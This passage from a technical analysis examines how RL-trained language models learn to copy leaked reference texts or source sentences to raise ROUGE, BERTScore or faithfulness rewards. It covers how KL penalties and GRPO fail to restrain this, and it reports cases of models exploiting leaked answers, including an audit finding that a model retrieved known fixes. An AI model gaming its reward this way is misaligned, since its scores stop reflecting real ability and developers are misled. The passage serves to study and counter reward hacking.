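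GRPO would reinforce such a copy strongly. If seven of the eight outputs in a group score 0.35 and the eighth copies a leaked reference text and scores 1, the group's mean is 0.43 and its standard deviation is 0.21. The copy then receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. But the policy has to produce the copy at least once before training can reinforce it.

A more accurate measure of text quality wouldn't solve the problem either, because a leaked reference text is usually a good answer, and a reader who doesn't know about the leak has no reason to mark it down. Padding is different because it makes a text worse, so a careful reader can object to it, as with the overlong critiques Wang and colleagues got by rewarding recall.

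### The reward for copying the source text

When the reference text stays hidden, the policy can't know which words the editor chose, so copying a sentence from the source is a gamble. Let $q$ be the chance that the reference text is a copy of that sentence, $a$ the average score of the copied sentence when it isn't, and $b$ the expected score of the policy's own wording. Copying earns more if

$$q+(1-q)\,a>b$$

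Suppose the editor used the opening sentence as the summary for three of ten articles, so $q=0.3$. For the other seven, the opening sentence scores 0.3 against the editor's summary, so $a=0.3$. A policy that always copies the opening sentence then averages $0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51$. If its own wording averages 0.35, copying raises its average score by 0.16.

The inequality can be rearranged to give the chance at which copying starts to earn more:

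$$q>\frac{b-a}{1-a}$$

With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.35$, the threshold is 0.05/0.7, or about 7%. If the policy learns to write summaries that average 0.6, the threshold rises to 43%, so a policy that matches the editor's wording well gains less from copying. If $a$ is larger than $b$, copying scores higher even when the editor never copies a sentence.

The formula assumes that an editor either copies a whole sentence or doesn't, but real editors do something in between. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, measured how much of CNN/Daily Mail's human-written summaries came from the articles. About 86% of the distinct words occurred in the article, but only 19% of the four-word sequences did. So $q is probably small for most sentences in this dataset, and the main incentive is to use the article's vocabulary. Copying is a simple way to do that,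 since the word an editor chose is much more likely to be the article's word than a synonym. ROUGE-1 gives full credit for each matching word, whereas ROUGE-2 also requires the neighbouring word to match.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of how large the incentive to copy is in practice. One of its baselines copied the first three sentences of the text. On CNN/Daily Mail, this baseline averaged 31.6 over three ROUGE scores, compared with 31.1 for a version of GPT-2 that had learned by imitation to write summaries. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, the baseline scored 11.8 and the imitation-trained model 11.9. Copying the opening regardless of its content thus scored about as well as the model's own summaries. A policy that learned which sentences to copy could do better, but these figures show no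 advantage as large as the one in the worked example.

BERTScore gives more credit for a good paraphrase, which can make copying from the source less attractive. Suppose that a copied sentence averages a BERTScore of $a = 0.85$ when the editor didn't use it, and that the policy's own wording averages $b = 0.90$ (both figures are invented). Copying then earns more only if $q$ is above 0.05/0.15, or 33%. Rescaling BERTScore doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies $b-a$ and $1-a$ by the same factor.

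When a reward adds ROUGE and BERTScore, the threshold lies between their separate thresholds. With the figures above and equal weights, it is

$$\frac{0.05+0.05}{0.70+0.15}\approx 12\%$$

At $q=0.3$, copying would earn more under ROUGE alone and under the sum, but not under BERTScore alone. Rescaling BERTScore raises the combined threshold from 12% to 21% if random sentence pairs have an average BERTScore of 0.8.

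The 2019 results of Li, Lei and colleagues are consistent with this. Their policy copied less wording from the article when trained on BERTScore alone than when trained on a mixture of ROUGE and likelihood, though the likelihood term may explain part of the difference.

### Measured copying under ROUGE rewards

Kryściński and colleagues also measured copying from the source before and after training with a ROUGE-L reward. They used the summariser that Paulus and colleagues designed, with and without an extra language model to help with phrasing. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences in the summaries that don't appear in the article.

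| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | Not in article |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, likelihood only | 39.21 | 33.5% |
| Basic model, ROUGE-L reward added | 41.02 | 32.5% |
| With extra language model, likelihood only | 39.43 | 33.6% |
| With extra language model, ROUGE-L reward added | 41.06 | 26.3% |

The figure is about 81% for the human-written summaries. The ROUGE reward increased copying slightly in one model and more clearly in the other, while ROUGE-1 rose by almost the same amount in both. The team also found that, across all their types of model, versions with more new phrases tended to have lower ROUGE scores, as one would expect if copying raises the score.

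However, most of the copying was there before reinforcement learning began. After likelihood training alone, two thirds of the four-word sequences in the model's summaries came from the article. The model had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source, and the team had trained it to use that mechanism for names and numbers. A similar model from 2017, trained without reinforcement learning, wrote summaries in which over 90% of the four-word sequences came from the article.

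A ROUGE reward can also reduce copying from the source, as it did for Parnell and colleagues. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of three-word sequences in their summaries that did not appear in the article rose by up to 13.8 points, which they credit to training objectives that encourage variety among the sampled summaries. ROUGE scores barely rose, so the more original wording scored about as well as the earlier wording. Whether a ROUGE reward increases copying therefore seems to depend on the model and the training method.

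Searches of arXiv found no experiment that measured copying of reference texts under a ROUGE reward, so the counselling paper's warning about such copying remains a prediction. ROUGE can't test it, because an output that matches the reference text gets the same score whether or not the policy copied it. An experiment would have to place reference texts in some prompts but not others, or replace them with misleading ones, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did with their mathematics answers.

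### Copying under human preferences

A policy can also learn to copy from the source without any reward for overlap. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a reward model fitted to about 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The reward model took the source and the summary as input but no reference text, and training included a KL penalty. The resulting policies, which the team called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail.

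The copying depended heavily on the starting model. When the team trained GPT-2 to imitate human-written summaries before using the preference reward, the figures were 6% and 30%. They also checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source didn't support.

| Training | Whole sentences copied, TL;DR | Whole sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
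|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | | | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation only | | | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The policies that copied most were by far the most accurate, since a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The others paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that changed the meaning. The team had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time before this training, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so the reward reinforced copying.

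That can't be the whole explanation, because labelers also preferred the copying policies' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the TL;DR posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used a shortcut, checking whether a summary was copied as a quick test of whether it was true. If so, the policy was exploiting that shortcut, because the labelers' judgements defined the reward.

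The copying was selective. On CNN/Daily Mail, the policy began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Reinforcement learning may not have caused this, since GPT-2 already avoided such openings before the training. Labelers still slightly preferred the baseline that always copied the first three sentences.

GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and a model that paraphrases well can be accurate with less copying. But *Copying Is Not Grounding* found in 2026 that copying from the source also rises under a reward for faithfulness.

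### Leaked answers that training didn't reinforce

A model's incentive to use a leak depends on how much reward it can get without the leak. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal tested this in a small pilot with a 3.35-billion-parameter model (*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, 2026). The model answered questions about a shop's records by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language, and received the reward if its query returned the same result as a reference query. To create a leak, the team gave each database an extra table containing the correct answers to half of that database's questions. The model could read this table like any other.

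The model never read the answer table on its own in 360 attempts. The team therefore added the behaviour to 35 of the 353 examples the model learned to imitate, after which it read the table in 16.9% of test samples. They then trained it using GRPO for 60 steps, and the rate fell to 2.1%, even though the table was still there and reading it could still earn the full reward.

In a second run, the reward also tested each query on altered copies of the database, where the saved answers were out of date. Reading the table earned no reward on those copies, and the rate fell to 1.5%. Removing the reward for the leak thus made almost no difference. The model's accuracy on the test questions, checked on several databases, rose from 8.1% to 15.4% with the simple reward and to 12.9% with the stricter one.

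Rai and colleagues attribute the decline to the lower reward for reading the table. Under the simple reward, outputs that read the table averaged 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the rest. This explanation is probably right, but GRPO compares outputs for the same question, and reading the table may have scored higher on some questions despite its lower overall average. The team says a more informative test would use questions the model can't otherwise solve, so that cheating scores higher than trying to solve them. The pilot also had only one run for each reward and used one small model, which the team had to teach to cheat.

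Honest work is at a much greater disadvantage under ROUGE than under the SQL reward. A correct SQL query gets the full reward however the model wrote it, so using a leak can at best equal it. An exact copy of a leaked reference text always gets a ROUGE score of 1, which a good summary in the policy's own words almost never does. The copy would therefore outscore nearly every honest summary, even on articles the policy can summarise perfectly well. So the SQL result gives little reason to expect a policy trained on ROUGE not to copy a leaked reference text.

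The policy might still rarely try copying, which would give training little copying to reinforce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a deliberate attempt to produce cheating, using about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of loophole. The problem descriptions contained hints that a model could use to work out the loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the loopholes very slowly, unless the researchers told them to look for loopholes.

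This reluctance may be specific to the Qwen models. After imitation training on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar loopholes in about 25% of cases without being asked, compared with under 5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A leaked reference text would be easier to use than many of these loopholes, because the policy would only have to repeat text already in its context.

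Stronger models do use leaks in realistic tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at problems from a software benchmark. A second model judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful solutions. The audit tested a finished model, so it doesn't show which reward taught the model this habit. Rogero also suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, which fits the expectation that leaks matter most on problems a policy can't solve.

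### Whether copying is specification gaming

Calling copying specification gaming implies that the score is a proxy for what the developer wants, that the developer wants the policy to be able to write without seeing the answer, and that copying doesn't show this ability. The first claim is easy to accept for ROUGE, because a false sentence about the court ruling can score higher than a true one. Whether the other two hold depends on what the policy copies and what the developer wants it to learn.

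If a student copies from an answer sheet in an exam, the marks no longer measure what the student knows. The student may know the material anyway, but the copied answers aren't evidence of it. An examiner could detect the copying by handing over a sheet with wrong answers, which is how Wang, Joshi and colleagues identified copying in their models. Similarly, when a policy reproduces a leaked reference text, its score isn't evidence that it can summarise. The developer wants summaries of articles that nobody has summarised yet, and those articles have no reference text to leak.

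Exploiting a leak is specification gaming even if the policy broke no rule, because it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, together with the reward, as part of the task specification, so a leak is the designer's mistake in the same sense as a badly chosen metric. The policy used the text it received in the way that raised its score most, which is a reason not to blame it.

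A more serious objection is that finding an existing answer can be a useful skill. An assistant that fixes a bug by installing a newer release may be doing what its user wants. Krakovna and colleagues accept that unexpected solutions range from undesirable to welcome, with no objective way to tell them apart. The student's case would also change if the exam were open-book. Whether using an available answer counts as gaming depends on whether the policy will have such answers when it is in use, and whether its users would be content for it to rely on them.

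Copying from the source should be treated separately from copying a leaked reference text, because some tasks ask for quotation. *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a system that builds summaries entirely from an article's own sentences, with ROUGE as the reward. *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does the same with a combination of ROUGE scores and a reward for sentences that read well together. Such systems can only copy, so they have to learn which sentences to choose. They are supposed to see the article, so copying from it is no sign of gaming. Using a leaked reference text to choose the sentences would still be gaming, because the system could match the leak without judging which sentences mattered.

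Copying from the source is a failure if the developer wants a summary in new words, but readers may not share that goal. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) compared several measures with human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Summaries with more phrases that weren't in the article got slightly lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.13 for readability and −0.10 for relevance. This suggests that new wording isn't valuable in itself. It isn't evidence that readers like copying, because some of the summaries came from the policy trained on ROUGE alone, and its broken fragments also count as new phrases. A developer who wants new wording has to reward it explicitly, which ROUGE doesn't do.

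Supervised training poses another problem for the argument. It is the usual first stage of teaching a model to summarise, and according to Böhm and colleagues it "pushes" the model to reproduce the reference texts. Nobody calls that gaming, but it would have to count as gaming if reproducing reference texts always did.

Imitation training uses the reference texts as examples of how to write, and developers then test the model on articles whose reference texts it has never seen. A model that learned to write as the editors would have does well on those articles, whereas a model that only memorised its training examples does badly. This failure is usually called overfitting. Reciting memorised reference texts during reinforcement learning is much the same thing, though it also meets the definition of gaming.

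Supervised models can exploit their objective in other ways too. Rogero gives the example of a system that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital they came from, since some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, where that clue no longer predicted the answer. Its training involved no leaked answers or reinforcement learning.

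## How a relative entropy penalty is meant to restrain the policy

Developers have often relied on the KL penalty to stop a policy from exploiting its reward. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an output, so it can't detect copying. It can only reduce the net reward for copying, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight β and on how often the reference model itself copies.

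### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training with the penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective then compares $\pi(y)$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. These products don't sum to one, but dividing them by their total $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

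$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with zero relative entropy from $\pi^*$, which is $\pi^*$ itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory.

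Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring output. The penalty makes the best policy keep some probability on every output that the reference model might write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to argue that a policy can't collapse onto a few outputs. But language models give at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens, including copied text, so the penalty never rules out copying.

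Suppose a policy can either copy a passage, for a reward of 1.0, or use its own wording, for a reward of 0.4. Under the formula, the best policy's odds of copying are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.6/\beta}$, which is 403 when β is 0.1 and 3.3 when β is 0.5. The table shows how often the best policy copies.

| Reference model copies | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Relative entropy of always copying |
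|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | over 99.9% | 80% | 3% | 2% | 4.6 nats |
| 30% of the time | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% | 44% | 1.2 nats |

The last column is the natural logarithm of 1/0.01 or 1/0.3, which gives a value in nats. When the reference model copies 30% of the time and β is 0.5, always copying would add a penalty of 0.6 and raise the expected reward by only 0.42, so it isn't worthwhile. Copying 59% of the time is worthwhile, because the first increases above 30% add little to the penalty.

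### Direction and estimation

The relative entropy in the formula, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the policy's outputs. It is large when the policy often produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's outputs and is large when the policy has stopped producing some of them. Most papers call the first "reverse" and the second "forward", but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) uses "reverse" for the second.

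The direction of relative entropy matters when a policy adopts a new behaviour. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an example in which the reference model is a simple bell curve and the policy, which has also drifted slightly in a harmless way, draws 5% of its outputs from a new cluster six standard deviations away. Adding the cluster raises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from 0.04 to 0.75, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ only from 0.04 to 0.09. Moving the cluster further away increases the first figure and barely changes the second. After a larger harmless drift, the cluster raises the first figure from 2.0 to 2.6, so even in this direction a developer who watched only the total could miss the new behaviour.

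For each token, training code computes the earlier estimate, called K1, which is the policy's log probability minus the reference model's. Another estimate, K3, equals $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, K1 was −1.61 and 0.59, while K3 is 2.39 and 0.14. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.368, the true relative entropy. K3 is never negative, and according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), many training programs use it instead of K1 for that reason.

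The code can use the estimate in two ways. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so that the policy gradient made outputs with a high penalty less probable. GRPO puts it in the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates to update the parameters. Differentiating the estimate doesn't account for how changing the parameters also changes which outputs the policy samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the result generally isn't the gradient of the relative entropy. With K1, the result averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy.

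Standard GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ for each token. On average, this gradient pushes a token's probability down with a strength of at most β, and the strength is nearly the same whether the reference model would have written that token once in a hundred times or once in a million. With K1 in the reward, the push keeps growing as the reference model's probability falls. Standard GRPO therefore restrains rare behaviour less than the formula for $\pi^*$ suggests.

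Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared these versions by training two language models on mathematics problems. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. It was sometimes unstable with K1 in the loss, and partly or completely collapsed with K3 in the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B with β at 0.05, training with K1 in the reward gave scores about 6% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. The models were rewarded for correct final answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about copying, but it shows that two programs with the same β can train quite different policies.

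### The case for relying on the penalty

Anyone who expects the penalty to prevent copying is assuming four things:

1. The reference model seldom copies.
2. Copying is therefore costly, because a policy that copies often has a high relative entropy.
3. β is large enough for this cost to outweigh the extra reward.
4. Learning to write better costs less than copying, so a β of that size still allows improvement.

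The argument works in part of the example. When the reference model copies 1% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy copies only 3% of the time, even though copying earns 2.5 times as much reward.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a reason to think that the penalty could be much larger for long outputs. It considers a policy that abandons real reasoning and optimizes only for agreement among its answers. If this policy departs from the reference model at a fixed share of its tokens, the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the output. If copying had the same effect, the penalty for copying a long passage would be prohibitively large.

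### When the reference model already copies

The reference model may copy a lot, as the imitation-trained summariser of Kryściński and colleagues did. If it does, the 30% row of the table is more realistic than the 1% row, and the penalty will make it harder to teach the policy to copy less.

The penalty may do little to discourage copying when the reference text has leaked into the prompt. The policy and the reference model receive the same prompt, so if it contains the editor's summary with a label such as "summary", the reference model is likely to repeat it too, and the penalty for copying is then very small.

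The reference model may also have memorised reference texts if its developers trained it to imitate them. Suppose it reproduces the right text half of the time. A policy that always reproduces that text then has a relative entropy of about 0.7 nats from the reference model. When β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.07, while the reward may rise by several tenths. This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result, but developers can check for memorisation by measuring how often the reference model reproduces reference texts from its training data.

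A predictive model may also give unwanted behaviour some probability for a more general reason. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference model that predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, what those people would do is uncertain, so a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions they would never take. A policy can then make those actions more common without moving far from the predictor.

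The proof treats the predictor as a weighted mixture of possible programs for human behaviour, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. One of these programs matches human behaviour until some new kind of event occurs, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Because the event has never happened, past data can't lower this program's weight, and more training data won't either unless they include the event. If the program takes 20 extra bits to describe, switching to its behaviour adds at most 14 nats to the relative entropy, however long the behaviour continues.

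Copying a passage from the prompt is simple to describe, so by this reasoning an ideal predictor wouldn't rule it out for an unusual prompt. Real language models are not ideal predictors, and Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it. But they found that Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that a policy trained with Mixtral as its reference model exploited this.

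### The cost of a copied passage

Even if the reference model rarely starts copying its prompt, it may readily continue a copy already begun. Repeated passages are common in ordinary text, so once a model has written the first few words of a sentence from its prompt, it will often give the next word of that sentence a high probability. Most of the penalty for copying then falls on the first few tokens.

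Suppose a policy copies a 30-token sentence (the probabilities here are invented). If the reference model gave each token a probability of 0.2, the penalty would be 48 nats. If it gave each of the first two tokens a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.97, the penalty would be 5.5 nats. With the same pattern, the penalty for a 100-token passage would be 7.6 nats. The penalty still grows with length, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* requires, but so slowly that it hardly discourages longer copies.

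*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for token sequences that would get an unusually high score from a learned reward model. The best sequence was so improbable that writing it once would incur a penalty of about 1,340 nats. A policy that wrote it only 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. The penalty is thus very effective against gibberish. But a sentence copied from a news article is fluent and on topic, so the reference model may assign it a log probability hundreds of nats higher than such gibberish.

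### Choosing β

How large β has to be depends on how much copying the developer will accept. If copying earns $g$ more than other outputs, the reference model copies with probability $p$ and the limit is $c$, where $c$ is above $p$, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{g}{\log\dfrac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-c)}}$$

If copying raises the reward by 0.6 and the limit on copying is 5% of outputs, β has to be at least 0.36 when the reference model copies in 1% of its outputs, and at least 0.15 when it copies in 0.1%. A β of 0.04, Hugging Face's old default, would be enough only if the reference model copied less than about once in 60 million outputs.

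A policy that copies so rarely would probably never learn to copy, even without the penalty. Chang and colleagues sampled 40,000 outputs for each model in their BLEU run, and a run of that size would almost certainly contain no copies for training to reinforce. With a small β, a policy may therefore avoid copying mainly because it never samples a copy, rather than because of the penalty. This protection is less reliable with ROUGE, which gives partial credit for partial copies, so a policy can learn to copy one phrase at a time.

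Some developers set a target for relative entropy instead of a fixed β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments, raising β slightly when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close. Whether this restrains copying depends on whether copying fits within the target. One of their experiments, on writing with positive sentiment, used a target of 8 nats. A policy that always copied would stay well within that target in both rows of the example.

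### What a large β does to useful learning

A large β also limits improvement. Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary summary 94% of the time (reward 0.4), writes a better one 5% of the time (reward 0.6) and copies 1% of the time (reward 1.0).

| β | Copy | Better summary | Ordinary summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 90% |
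| 0.2 | 16% | 11% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 7% | 18% |

No value of β makes the policy write the better summary more than about 11% of the time, because a large β keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets copying dominate. Always writing the better summary would give a relative entropy of 3.0 nats, compared with 4.6 for always copying, so the assumption that useful learning requires less divergence is true here. But copying yields more reward per nat, so for any β, training raises the odds of copying relative to the better summary, by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$. To reverse this, a developer would have to change the reward.

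*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes policies' loss of variety to the pressure to maximise expected reward. In its analysis, the penalty only opposes that pressure, so it needs careful tuning.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the penalty holds back learning even when the reward is accurate. If the reference model is sometimes wrong, the best policy under the penalty is sometimes wrong too. If the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy is correct 65% of the time when β is 0.5 and over 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. The penalty therefore reduces accuracy seriously only when β is fairly large, but preventing copying may require a β that large.

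The paper proposes a narrower penalty that compares the policy with the reference model only on correct outputs. The policy can then become correct more often without being penalized, as long as it keeps the same mix of correct outputs. For scores such as ROUGE, the paper suggests counting an output as correct if its score exceeds a threshold. This might restrain copying if good paraphrases also passed the threshold, because a shift from paraphrases to copies would change the mix. But many good paraphrases have low ROUGE scores, and if only copies passed, the penalty would not limit how common copies became.

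Older experiments suggest that a relative entropy penalty often does little more than limit how far training goes. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on an imperfect reward while tracking a second reward that stood for real quality. As the policy moved away from the reference model, real quality rose and then fell. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that adding the penalty gave a higher imperfect reward at the same relative entropy, but no higher real reward. Stopping the training early would have worked about as well. These results concern learned reward models and policies that are several years old, so they don't establish how much early stopping would help against copying under ROUGE.

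### Bounded rewards and heavy tails

ROUGE can't exceed 1, which limits how far the best policy can depart from the reference model. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}$$

No output becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β at 0.5 this factor is 7.4, so an output that the reference model writes once in a million times stays below eight in a million. At 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at 0.04 it is about 72 billion, which is too large to give any practical protection. If the reward is the unweighted sum of ROUGE and BERTScore, each ranging from 0 to 1, the factor becomes $e^{2/\beta}$, or 55 at a β of 0.5.

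The limit on how much more likely an output can become applies to the best policy for a given β. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a cap on relative entropy doesn't guarantee this limit. For example, a policy could raise the probability of one output from one in a million to one in a hundred, making it 10,000 times as likely, with a relative entropy of only 0.08 nats.

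Unbounded rewards can cause a much worse failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$ increases the average reward by at least 1, with a relative entropy of only about 0.00003 nats. If those extreme rewards come from scoring errors, the average reward rises without any improvement in quality.

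This result doesn't apply directly to ROUGE. ROUGE scores can't exceed 1, so an output that occurs once in a million times can add at most a millionth to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent the failure. The two learned reward models they tested also appeared to be light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues also have a reassuring theorem, but it doesn't cover ROUGE either. If the reward is true quality plus an error, and both are light-tailed, then quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. This requires quality to have no upper bound and the error to be independent of quality, which they say seems false in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but large errors occur only among outputs of middling quality. Selecting for a high enough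 score then picks out those outputs, and average quality is no better than before. Copying under ROUGE is similar, because the policy can repeat the behaviour that earns the undeserved part of the score. A bounded reward prevents a policy from gaining a lot through very rare outputs, but the policy in the example gains by copying 80% of the time.

### GRPO's effective β

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes the balance between the reward and the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that with large groups, this is equivalent to leaving the rewards undivided and multiplying β by the standard deviation. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the effective β is at most half the nominal value.

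The effective β is often much smaller than the chosen β. When the policy in the two-output example copies 1% of the time, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.06, so a β of 0.5 acts like one of 0.03. Rewards for real outputs vary more. If the scores of ordinary summaries had a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective β would be about 0.06.

Vojnovic and Yun also derive the policy that GRPO settles on when there are only two possible outputs. The table applies their formula for large groups to the example, again with a reference model that copies 1% of the time.

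| β | Copying, raw rewards | Copying, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 80% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% |

Under GRPO, the output with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$. This holds however small its advantage in reward and however rarely the reference model writes it, as long as that probability isn't zero. Copying would be just as common if it earned 0.41 instead of 1.0. The limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ therefore doesn't apply. Part of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and part from GRPO's use of K3 in the loss.

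The formula leaves out GRPO's cap on the size of each step, and it describes the policy that training would eventually converge to, which a short run may never reach. Training still doesn't reinforce copying if the policy has never sampled a copy. But a developer who chose β from the raw-reward formula and then trained with GRPO could get far more copying than expected.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

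Use of the penalty varied in 2025 and 2026. Hugging Face's library now leaves it out by default. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, from August 2026, reports that some training methods remove the penalty to encourage exploration, but warns that this makes a model more likely to lose abilities it already had. Companies may train their own models differently from these published methods and default settings.

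Much of this work concerns mathematics and programming, where a checker can test the final answer. Rewording a wrong answer usually won't make it pass, so developers there have less reason to worry about the policy departing from the reference model. This reason for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to ROUGE or BERTScore, which can give a false sentence a higher score than a true one.

Shah and colleagues found that a larger β led to lower scores in their mathematics runs. But when the policy learned from outputs written by older versions of itself, as often happens in large training runs, a β of 0.005 stabilized training that was otherwise unstable. A penalty that small can still do almost nothing to prevent copying. In the example with raw rewards, it would let training multiply the odds of copying by $e^{120}$.

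## Which countermeasures have reduced copying in experiments

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026) provides the best experimental evidence about countermeasures, comparing a KL penalty, a direct penalty on copying and a new kind of reward. The training reward in its experiments was the share of an answer's sentences that the source passages supported, as judged by a small language model built to verify claims. Unlike ROUGE, this reward uses no reference text, so the experiments concern only copying from the source. ROUGE can also favour such copying, but for a different reason: the editor of the reference text may have used the source's words. The results may therefore not carry over fully to ROUGE.

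### A KL penalty and a copy penalty

The models answered questions from one to five retrieved passages, with a prompt to answer "in your own words". The researchers measured the copy share, counting a word as copied if it was part of a sequence of at least five words that appeared verbatim in the passages. They classified a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were copied, and as authored otherwise.

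Copied sentences usually pass the checker. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 4.2% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 15.3% of those it wrote itself. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

With these figures, the reward rises from 0.85 for an answer with no copying to 0.96 for a fully copied one, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. A better checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. Human labels on another dataset show the same pattern, with errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of those the model wrote itself.

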